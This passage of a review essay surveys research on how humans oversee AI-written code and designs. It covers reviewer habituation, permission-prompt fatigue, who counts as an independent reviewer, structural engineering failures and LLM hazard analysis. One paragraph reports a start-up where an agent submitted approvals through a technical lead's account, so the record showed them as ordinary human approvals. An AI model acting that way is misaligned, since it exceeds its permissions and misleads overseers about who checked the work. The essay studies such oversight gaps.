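The screen recordings from the same sessions are more convincing. The researchers split each session into the stretches between prompts and noted what the student looked at in each one. With the chat assistant, students read code in 73% of stretches on their own projects and 62% on the unfamiliar application. With the agent, the figures were 29% and 34%. Students looked at the running program in 83% of stretches with the agent, compared with 47% with the assistant.

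The drop in code reading was large and statistically significant even with eleven people. They mostly told the agent how the program should look or behave, as in "Make the shadow a little bigger", while they more often asked the assistant how the code worked or where to put something. The most common sequence with the agent was to write a prompt and then go straight to the running program, without reading the code or the agent's account of what it had done.

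Some of the difference in checking comes from how the tools work. The assistant's users often had to put its changes into the files themselves, so they had to open the code even if they didn't want to check it. Moving between files also counted as reading code in the recordings. The students may therefore have checked code less often with the assistant than was recorded, and the real difference may be smaller. No one tested what the students understood afterwards.

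Running the program is often the quickest way to check something visible, like the lamp shop's wish list button, but it can easily miss a hidden choice, like the nightly program.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator who ran into this problem with software written by agents. Testing changes on a copy of the system worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in things the operator could not inspect directly, such as backups, automatic recovery and monitoring coverage. Additional reviewers and monitors helped, but their reports were not reliable enough to accept as fact, and someone still had to notice when a monitor was broken.

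## Does human review weaken over time?

Most experiments on complacency lasted a few hours at most, but an engineer at the lamp shop may review an agent's work for years. If those reviews get slightly more careless every month, the team may not notice, because each one still ends in an approval. GitHub and similar sites record who reviewed each pull request and what they wrote, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time.

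### What review is for

A code reviewer reads a proposed change before it goes into the program, then approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. The obvious purpose is to find faults, but Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that projects also use review to pass on knowledge and negotiate responsibility. If one engineer builds a gift card feature for the lamp shop and a colleague reviews it, both know how the feature works and have accepted some responsibility for it.

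Passing on knowledge through review matters even more when an agent writes the code. Nobody at the shop has learned how the gift cards work by building them, so the reviewer may be the only person who learns it. A review can therefore be worth doing even if it finds no faults.

Many code reviews were cursory long before AI agents existed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cite research on human-written code that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. Any decline has to be measured against that baseline.

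### More approvals, fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects between January and July 2025. It put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
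| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the other reviews left comments without a verdict. The number of comments per review fell by 22%.

Comparing the two ends makes the change look as large as possible. When the researchers instead split each person's reviews in half, approval rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) re-examined the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and described the shift as small and gradual. They also found that the comments, though fewer, stayed about as long and specific as before.

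The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests spent most of that time waiting in a queue, which is plausible, but GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spends reading.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise in approvals. One is that agents improved for everyone during those months, in which case approval should rise with the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent pull requests the person had reviewed so far. The number of past reviews predicted approval, but the date had hardly any effect. However, both increase together for any one person, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model had little information to separate their effects.

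Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, which suggests that easier work doesn't explain the rise. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin. This makes it less likely that improvements in one agent caused the rise, though the comparison includes few reviewers.

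### Less care or better code?

The main gap is that nobody measured the quality of the code. If the agents' later pull requests were better, reviewers were right to approve more of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the agents received updates during 2025.

The controls also don't rule out that people got better at using agents. The person who reviews an agent's pull request is often the one who requested it, and after a dozen attempts may write clearer instructions and know which tasks not to give the agent. The pull requests would then improve with the reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is the pattern the researchers found.

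They lean towards habituation as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while reviewers with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. They think people with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply. I don't find this convincing, because reviewers have less to comment on when the code is good, and it is sensible to inspect less when faults are rarer.

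The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it counts reviews, and one pull request can have several. If an engineer comments on a pull request twice and then approves it, one review in three is an approval, or 33%. If the engineer comments on the next pull request only once before approving it, the rate is 50%. The engineer approved both, but the rate rose by 17 points, more than the whole shift in the table. The engineer might have commented less because they had become careless or because the agent had made fewer mistakes.

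Some evidence suggests that agents' code deserved trust. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests from five agents with human-written ones from roughly the same period. The agents' code was less likely to contain a security smell (odds ratio 0.63), a pattern that often signals a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the code. If 10% of human pull requests had one, about 6.5% of the agents' would. But automatic tools can find many of these smells, and code without them may still not fit the system's design.

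It is unclear whether lighter reviews let more faults through. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer comments and other review items. Within the same project, however, pull requests with more review items were more likely to need a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more review and also break more often, so we can't use these comparisons to estimate how many faults a more careful review would have caught.

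### More changes get a human review

While individual reviewers were approving more, projects were having people review a larger share of their AI agents' changes. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than 50% of the agents' changes merged into these projects had no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The share of projects that accepted every agent change without review fell from 34% to 13%.

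The median time from opening an agent's change to merging it also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. For human-written changes, it rose from about five hours to eight.

Both trends can be true because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what regular reviewers did when they reviewed one. Suppose agents deliver 100 changes to a project in each of two periods. In the first period, people review 50 of them and leave one comment on each. In the second, they review 88 and leave an average of 0.79 comments on each. The average review has fewer comments, but the total rises from 50 to about 70.

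The two datasets also overlap by only a few months, since the one Yu and colleagues used ends in July 2025, when many projects had just begun using agents. New reviewers also join all the time, so if each one starts out strict and relaxes with experience, a growing project's average strictness could still stay the same.

### Who counts as a reviewer?

A project can require someone other than the author to review each change, but when an agent makes the change, it isn't obvious who the author is. Agarwal and colleagues show that the result can reverse depending on who is counted as the author.

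| Who reviewed the change | Agents' changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(These figures give every project equal weight and include the early months, so more of the agents' changes lack a human review than in the February 2026 figure.)

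Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is just a tool and the person who invoked it is the author, someone else reviewed about 25% of the agents' changes, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents' changes rises to about 66%.

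I think the answer depends on the purpose of the review. The person who invoked the agent didn't write the code, so they may well spot a fault in it. They are less likely to notice something they forgot to ask for, such as what happens to a gift card when the customer returns half an order. The stricter definition is better for sharing knowledge and for responsibility, because otherwise at most one person has learned how the change works, and that same person requested, checked and approved it.

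It can also be unclear whether a person reviewed the change at all. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 263 changes at a financial start-up that required an approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the technical lead's account. Some approvals passed on a decision the lead had made, while others were the agent's own, and nobody had recorded which were which. This was one small company with an unusual way of working, but GitHub displayed all 71 as ordinary human approvals, and a researcher who saw only the public record would have counted them that way.

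Review records can also understate human review, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents, and only AI reviews on another 23%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

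The content of those reviews did differ. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written ones. Giving such an instruction takes some attention, but a reviewer can tell an agent to fix a failing check without knowing why it failed.

Studies disagree even on how much discussion agents' pull requests receive. Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on 50% of agents' pull requests, compared with 38% of human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human-written ones. The studies may disagree partly because they differ in whose comments they count, since Duma and colleagues found that AI tools wrote 72% of the review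 comments on agents' pull requests.

### Routine approval

Agents also ask for permission while they work, such as before running a command or changing a file. These requests can come dozens of times a day, so people have far more chances to get used to approving them than to approving pull requests. They also matter for oversight because a pull request may not show everything the agent did. If the lamp shop's agent asks to delete some old order data and an engineer clicks "yes", the deletion may never appear in the pull request that a colleague reviews.

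According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex. The percentage alone can't show this, because someone who reads every request carefully would also approve 97% if that many were harmless. Anthropic made this claim while explaining why it had made a mode with fewer interruptions the default.

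Users' own accounts are better evidence of habituation. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. Their repeated approvals may therefore come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long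 people had used agents.

New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may prefer to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approve each step. If they are actually watching, this can be better oversight than routinely approving every request.

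### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a reviewer has checked 17 pull requests from an agent, the median number in the study by Yu and colleagues, and has found no faults. This record can't rule out a fault rate of about 16% at the usual 95% level of confidence, even though it would be natural to start trusting the agent by then. If 16% of the agent's pull requests contained a fault, a run of 17 without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.84^17). After 40 clean pull requests, the upper limit is still about 7%, and it takes roughly 300 to bring it down to 1%.

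These limits assume the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer notices only half of them, 17 clean reviews are compatible with a fault rate of about 32%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence when the reviewer doesn't understand the system well, although it may feel just as reassuring. The limits also assume the agent and the type of work stay the same, but companies often replace an agent's model long before anyone has reviewed 300 of its pull requests.

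The upper limit isn't a best guess. A reviewer who has also seen the agent do well in other people's projects may reasonably expect a much lower fault rate. That trust would be based on the wider evidence, to which the reviewer's own 17 approvals would add little.

Reviewers report being more cautious with AI-written code than with human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they were short of time and couldn't verify part of a change, 44% said they would block an AI-written one until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written one. People who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests distrusted them only very slightly less.

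These answers are hard to reconcile with reviewers' behavior in June 2025, when they were approving agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than human ones. The survey reached different people a year later, and some of them may have become stricter after bad experiences. They may also have described how they review at their best, since a reviewer can sincerely believe that AI-written code needs extra care and still skim it after reviewing several other pull requests that day.

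### When is a review worth its cost?

The earlier comparison of a review's cost with the faults it prevents assumed that the reviewer always finds the fault. If reviewers can miss it, and we still count only the money saved, a review is worth doing when

**chance of a fault × chance of finding it × loss it would cause > cost of the review**

In an invented example, an agent's pull request has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that would cost the lamp shop $10,000. A careful review costs $60 of an engineer's time, and an engineer who knows the system well would find the fault 60% of the time. The review therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $120, twice its cost.

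Now suppose the engineer has skimmed the last forty pull requests and no longer knows how the shop's parts fit together. The chance of finding the fault has dropped to 25%, so the review saves an average of only $50. That is less than the review costs, so it is reasonable to skip it, but only because the engineer skimmed the earlier ones. Skipping this one will leave the engineer knowing even less about the system, with even less reason to review the next.

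With these numbers, a review costs more than it saves on average when the chance of finding the fault falls below 30%. Lost understanding can also raise the cost. If the engineer has to spend twice as long working out what the code is for, the review costs $120 and needs a 60% chance of finding the fault to break even.

The calculation leaves out what the engineer learns from the review. Suppose five careful reviews would bring the chance of finding a fault back up to 60%. The shop would lose $10 on each of them, or $50 in total, and then gain $60 on every review after that, so the first of those later reviews would recover the whole loss. For a large system, catching up might take fifty reviews, and the shop would need about nine more to recover the $500. A manager who judges each review on its own would not approve the first, because it loses $10.

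Better agents could make review too expensive to justify by the faults it catches. If only one pull request in 200 had a serious fault, even an engineer who found every fault would save an average of $50 per review, less than the $60 the review costs. The team would then have to decide whether understanding the system is worth $60 by itself. It would also have to confirm that the fault rate was that low, which would take about 600 reviews in which an engineer who never misses a serious fault found none.

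### How neglect can feed on itself

Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar loop in their theory of how agents change code review. They had LLMs label passages in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by practitioners, then manually mapped 67 links between 26 factors, such as review load and code quality.

The loop begins when agents produce more code but the team has the same number of reviewers, so each reviewer has more to read. Reviewers respond by giving each change less attention, which the theory calls lower review depth. They may also get tired of reviewing and lose the motivation to do it well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, which offers some support for this part of the loop.

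Shallow reviews in turn reduce understanding. A reviewer who skims a change doesn't form the mental model that close reading would build, which adds to the team's cognitive debt. The next change to the same part of the system is then harder to judge, so the reviewer either needs more time, which adds to the load, or misses more. Skimming also gives the reviewer less practice, which weakens a skill that applies to any system.

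The practitioners say agents' code makes this worse because it usually looks tidy, which makes reviewers less vigilant. They add that the code often comes without an explanation, so reviewers have to work out what it is meant to do before judging whether it does it.

Reviewers can lose understanding of a system if they stop reading its code line by line. Some practitioners recommend checking an agent's intentions and architecture and leaving the individual lines to automatic tools. Agarwal and colleagues predict that cognitive debt will grow under this arrangement even when people review carefully. An engineer at the lamp shop might approve the idea of a nightly price check every time it comes up without knowing that the check retries when the mail company is down.

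The theory also includes factors that can counter this decline. Sceptical reviewers read more closely and learn more, which makes the next review easier. Rules about which changes need careful human review can protect time for it. The same loop can therefore improve or weaken a team's understanding, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that the outcome depends more on how the team organises its reviews than on the agents.

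All of this is a theory about what practitioners believe. The people who write blog posts about code review aren't typical engineers, some of them sell review tools, and an LLM may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues present the links in the theory as claims for others to test.

The link from understanding to finding faults has the best experimental support. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found 88.5% of the planted faults in code they had written themselves and 67% in code they had never seen. That drop is much smaller than the one from 60% to 25% in the lamp shop example, and reviewing would have been worthwhile at either rate. But the code consisted of single methods with a description of what they should do. When online workers checked emissions figures, they caught only 31% of the errors that required knowing the rules, barely above the rate at which a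 review stopped being worthwhile in the example. Many serious design faults are probably more like these errors than the faults planted in the code.

Losing understanding would also weaken the safeguard that reviewers say they rely on most for AI-written changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55% said that being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves is what most often convinces them to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. For tests, the figures were 24% and 41%. To reason through the critical cases of a gift card, an engineer has to know that refunds, discounts and old invoices all depend on the price.

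Nobody has yet followed a team through the whole loop between understanding and review. Every few months, a good study would measure what reviewers understand about their system, how closely they read, and how many faults they miss. Researchers could measure missed faults by planting harmless ones, as Oertel and colleagues did, because an approval on GitHub looks the same whether the reviewer found nothing wrong or didn't look.

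## What is known from structural, mechanical and other physical engineering?

Nearly all the evidence on engineers so far concerns software. But structural engineers have used computers to check their designs since about 1970, and investigators have worked out in detail why some of those designs failed. The programs were not LLMs and only did calculations on designs that people had made. Still, like someone reviewing an agent's pull request, their users had to decide how far to trust a result they had not worked out themselves.

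### How finite element analysis works

A wall breaks when the stress in it, the force per unit of area, is more than the material can bear. Exact formulas for stress exist only for simple shapes. For anything more complicated, engineers use finite element analysis, which divides the structure into small elements that meet at points called nodes. Within each element the program uses a simple approximation, for example that the material stretches evenly. It then works out how much force it would take to move each node and combines the results into one large set of equations:

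**K × u = f**

Here f lists the known forces on the nodes, u lists the unknown distances the nodes move, and K describes the structure's stiffness. The program solves for u, uses it to find how much each element stretches, and calculates the stress from the stretch.

The approximation can underestimate the highest stress. In a steel rod hanging from a ceiling, stress rises from zero at the bottom to a maximum at the top, which carries the rod's whole weight. If an engineer models the rod as one element that stretches evenly, the calculated stress is the average, which is half the true stress at the top. Two elements give 75% of the true value and ten give 95%. Engineers therefore repeat an analysis with smaller elements until the answer stops changing. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, set this check as an exercise using part of a platform that sank.

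### The loss of Sleipner A

In August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord to prepare it for its deck. The base was 110 metres high and had 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand its pressure. Workers heard a loud bang, and within 18 minutes the base had sunk.

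Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the field's operator, blamed the loss of the Sleipner structure on a tricell wall that was too weak. The engineers' analysis divided the base into 23,000 elements, but in the area that failed it gave only 53% of the true shear force, which pushes one part of a wall to slide past the next. Norwegian Contractors later tested eight full-scale sections and confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

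Besides using the wrong force, the engineers had arranged the steel bars in the corners badly and had not designed the joint between the walls separately. Statoil concluded that the joint would have been wrong even if the analysis had given the right forces.

In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) also identify a fault in the design code, the published rules that engineers follow for concrete structures. According to the code's formula, the wall should have withstood the water pressure at a depth of 120 metres. It needed to withstand the pressure at 70 metres, or 105 with the intended safety factor of 1.5, but it failed at about 65. An engineer who had recalculated the force correctly by hand and then used the code's formula might therefore still have approved the wall. Collins and Vecchio had worked for the firm that designed the base, so they had some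 reason to stress the code's share of the blame. But their own analysis predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the actual depth.

The engineers checked some of the results by hand. The software picked out critical places for them to check, but it left out the ends of the tricell walls because its selection relied on the same faulty calculations. Someone who reads only the files that an agent's summary lists as important can miss errors in the same way. Statoil found that few people had evaluated the results independently, and the project's formal quality checks also missed the errors.

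Collins and colleagues argue that simple hand calculations can nearly always give the most important quantities, and that doing them catches mistakes and improves engineers' understanding. The design of the replacement platform supports the first point. Each day of delay cost perhaps $1 million, so instead of waiting for corrected software, the engineers designed the new base with slide-rule methods from twenty years earlier. Most of it had been built by the time the new computer results arrived. Presumably some of the engineers still knew those methods, but engineers facing a similar failure in 2040 may not.

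### The Hartford arena roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed during a snowstorm in January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had left. It was a lattice of steel bars measuring 91 by 110 metres. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) explains that the engineers had departed from standard practice in several ways to save money, and relied on an advanced computer analysis to show that the design was safe.

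The designers' model left out the smaller bars meant to brace the main ones. A slender bar under compression can buckle, bowing sideways until it gives way, and the load it can carry falls with the square of the distance between its braces. The outer bars in the top layer had a brace every 9.1 metres instead of every 4.6, so they could carry about a quarter of the intended load before buckling. According to the firm that investigated for the city, the designers would have seen the problem if they had modelled the bracing and put the roof's load in the right places.

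The engineers also had plenty of warning. When workers lifted the roof into place, it sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then struggled to fit panels to the bent frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay. A year after the roof was finished, a member of the public reported the sag, and the engineers again said the roof was safe.

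Martin and Delatte think overconfidence in the computer played a large part in the collapse, and the engineers' response to the sag supports this view. A prediction that is wrong by a factor of two clearly shows that someone's mental model is wrong. But the engineers also underestimated the roof's own weight by about a fifth, the construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city skipped the outside review it usually required. Investigators also disagreed about how the collapse began, and one blamed a weld that held up the scoreboard.

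These accidents show that engineers can trust a calculation too much, but they don't show that computers reduced engineers' understanding of structures. Structures designed with slide rules also collapsed. Investigators study the structures that collapse, so we can't learn from their reports how many faults the same software helped to prevent.

### Experiments on AI advice

In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), Zhang, Raina and colleagues compared design teams that had AI advice with teams that did not, and abruptly changed the problem partway through. AI improved the early results of low-performing teams, but it hurt high-performing teams both before and after the change. One plausible reason is that strong teams have less to gain from advice and still have to spend time judging it.

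*Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) found the opposite. Teams with AI performed better, adapted better when the researchers disrupted the team, and explored a wider range of designs. The effect may depend on the tool, or on whether the disruption affects the problem or the team. Neither study used an LLM agent like those engineers use today.

More recent experiments have tested generative design software, which produces a shape for a part from an engineer's description of what the part must do. Suppose the lamp shop starts making its own wall lamps and needs a bracket. The engineer enters the positions of the screws and the load case, meaning the forces the bracket must withstand. If the engineer enters the lamp's weight but forgets that customers will pull on the arm to turn it, the software will produce a bracket that can hold the lamp but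 may not withstand the pulling.

In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), mechanical designers who used an AI design tool without extra support all specified the load case incorrectly, and none of their brackets passed the structural analysis. Designers who also had a support agent to prompt their thinking did better. They did about as well with an agent that got them to plan and sketch as with agents that raised more new considerations.

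An earlier experiment, *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023), had a similar result. All the participants who designed an engine bracket had experience with such parts, but only one produced a design that they were satisfied with and that met the requirements for both shape and strength. These failures may be due more to unfamiliar software than to lost understanding. The participants had watched an introductory video, and people who use the tool every week might set up the loads correctly. Still, knowing how to design a bracket evidently did not guarantee that participants could specify one in the software.

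*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) offers the closest thing to evidence on learning. Participants designed sets of gears with an AI model in two modes. In one mode, the model generated candidate designs, and none met the requirements at first. Most participants looked for patterns in the failures and changed the target values. In the other mode, the model recommended its top choices. Nobody changed the requirements in this mode, and some took the first recommendation. One participant said this mode might teach people less than they expect. That is one person's impression, but it fits the finding that programmers learn from the errors they run into.

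AI's effect on the quality of designs is also uncertain. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), average scores for building designs rose from 2.82 to 2.90 between the first design and the revision for people using generative AI, and fell from 2.92 to 2.79 for people who searched for earlier buildings instead. The difference is 0.58 standard deviations in AI's favour, but the plausible range runs from 0.48 against it to 1.64 in its favour. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that engineers choose differently among AI-generated designs depending on whether they see pictures or performance figures.

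No one seems to have measured how well engineers understand a physical design that AI made for them. A direct test would resemble the planted-fault experiment in software. Engineers would design one bracket by hand and one with AI. Researchers would then weaken both and see which faults the engineers found.

### LLMs in mechanical, structural and chip design

General-purpose LLMs can now do a fair amount of mechanical design. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on computer-aided design (CAD). GPT-6 Astra built parts and assemblies and developed designs from descriptions of their function. Its errors were mostly in relationships, such as how parts connect and which dimensions depend on which others. For example, a bracket can look right on screen, but its screw holes may not move as they should when someone makes it wider. The study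 therefore advises professionals to check how a CAD model responds to changes as well as its initial shape. When GPT-6 Astra tried to correct its own work, it fixed some defects but sometimes made the geometry worse.

In structural engineering, *Vibe Building* (2026) describes LLM agents that write finite element models, design reinforced concrete, choose foundation types and review designs. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) found that agents working without feedback complied with the design code 56.8% of the time. When a separate program checked each proposal and sent it back for correction, compliance rose to 98.6% without a better LLM. But the tricell wall on Sleipner A also satisfied the code's strength formula, so an automatic check against the code might not have prevented its failure.

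Chip designers are the best-studied professionals in this area. *Controlling Context* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 hardware and software engineers at a large chip company, all heavy users of its internal chat assistants. None saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools. They trusted their existing checks to catch mistakes. In chip design, these checks take up more than half of the development effort. The engineers worried more about answers that were too generic or that misread a table.

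These engineers also kept their requests small. One got good results with 10 to 20 lines of code at a time but found that the tool could go "off the rails" with 100. Another wanted it to write only small components, to keep control of the whole project. Most thought it inappropriate to generate large amounts of code with AI because that would undermine their checks. Working in small pieces probably preserves much of their understanding, though coding agents have since made it easier to abandon the habit.

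Moss and colleagues, who work at Intel, did not test what the engineers understood or how many errors they caught. Some of the checks depend on experience, because engineers inspect designs by eye, using a sense of what "looks right or wrong" that they find hard to put into words. Automated tests would keep working if that sense faded, but they only find the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.

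### Hazard analysis

Before a chemical plant opens, engineers often carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through a diagram of the plant piece by piece and ask what would happen if, say, a pipe had no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. For each deviation they record causes, consequences and safeguards. The work is slow and produces many pages of tables, so it is tempting to give it to an LLM.

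In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs the same plant diagram and compared their tables with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid, so a reviewer who judged the tables by appearance would have been badly misled. The LLMs, which included GPT-4o, were old by the time the study came out, and newer ones may do much better.

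Tests of other methods also found mixed results. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites research in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT listed for a system, such as telling a brake to engage too late. In another study, 64% of LLM responses contained something useful.

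Siddique is more worried about the hazards an LLM leaves out. Engineers who start from its list may think only of similar hazards, spend their time checking the list instead of adding to it, and doubt any hazard they think of that the LLM didn't mention. Managers who see a draft in minutes may also give the engineers less time, and Siddique theorizes that these four effects multiply together.

Suppose a hypothetical system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and an LLM finds 50. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, the engineer finds 35 of the 50 hazards the LLM missed, for a combined total of 85. But suppose the engineer reads the LLM's list first, and each of the four effects cuts the engineer's own discoveries by a fifth. The engineer then finds only 14 of the 50 missed hazards (35 × 0.8⁴), and the combined total is 64, fewer than the 70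 the engineer would find alone.

The result depends entirely on the size of the effects, which nobody has measured in safety engineering. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying the AI's output, but this is a guess based on research in other fields. If each effect were 5% instead of 20%, the total would be about 79, and the LLM would clearly help even someone who read its list first.

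Researchers have also not established whether engineers catch the errors in these analyses during normal work. Experts found many errors in the tests, but they were grading the output, which is different from reading a long table before a deadline. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), which concerns a method for finding unsafe commands, leaves how engineers interpret and validate AI-generated results to future work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) warns that developers without safety training might use LLMs to do a more superficial analysis. Some of those developers would otherwise do no hazard analysis.

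### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the plans for many public works, and may do so only if they were in responsible charge of the design. According to *Responsible Charge*, a statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, this means taking an active part from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design is not enough.

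Responsible charge is a stricter standard than most software teams apply to coding agents. An engineer who types a request, waits for the result and reviews it carefully could approve a pull request, but would have trouble claiming responsible charge of a bridge designed the same way.

NSPE's ethics board applied the rule to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In that case, an engineer had AI software draft plans for changes to a groundwater system and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required. The engineer had years of experience, so lack of competence was not the problem. The board did not object to the software itself, but judged that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge.

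Professional bodies now broadly agree that using AI doesn't reduce an engineer's responsibility, but they differ in how much understanding they ask for. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) states that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) tells engineers to approve only work they "understand sufficiently" and can justify. It also recommends independent review when AI influences a design decision.

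In August 2025, NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, adopted a position that calls for independent checks of AI results (*Licensure Exchange*, 2025). The position is guidance, and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors told its licensees in January 2026 that it had not become law or rule in Idaho.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), the state's licensing board, has the most demanding guidelines. It requires engineers to be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program and to answer questions about the decisions. This comes close to a test of understanding. If reproducing the output means repeating every step by hand, nobody could do it for a model with 23,000 elements, but engineers could meet a looser version of the requirement by using simpler methods to reach roughly the same forces and dimensions.

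These rules set out what engineers should understand, but no one has published data on whether engineers who seal AI-assisted designs have that understanding. A seal on a drawing, like an approval on a pull request, shows who is responsible but not how closely they checked the work. Many engineers also work outside the licensing system, since most US states do not require a licence to design products inside a manufacturing company.

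### How the safeguards compare with those of software

Physical engineering has safeguards that many software projects lack, and Sleipner A and Hartford show how several can fail on the same project.

| Safeguard | Sleipner A | Hartford arena |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | Its formula overestimated the wall's strength | Some bars broke its rules |
| Independent check | Few independent evaluations of the results | The city skipped its usual outside review |
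| Physical test or measurement | The wall failed during the test itself | The roof sagged twice as far as predicted, and the engineers dismissed it |
| Safety margin | Intended to hold 1.5 times the pressure, held about 0.9 | Fell at about half the load it should have carried |

The table is not a fair measure of how well the safeguards work, because neither project had a thorough independent check and reports rarely cover roof failures that reviewers prevented. Software teams have rough equivalents in code review and automated tests, but usually nothing like a safety margin. A bracket twice as strong as it needs to be can survive a 10% error in the load, but no similar margin would stop a reversed condition in the lamp shop's refund code from causing wrong refunds.

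Software is easier to test and repair than physical structures. An online shop can test its whole checkout thousands of times a day and undo a bad change in minutes, whereas Norwegian Contractors lost its platform when it sank. Engineers of physical systems therefore have more reason to find faults in a design before building it, which requires understanding how it works.

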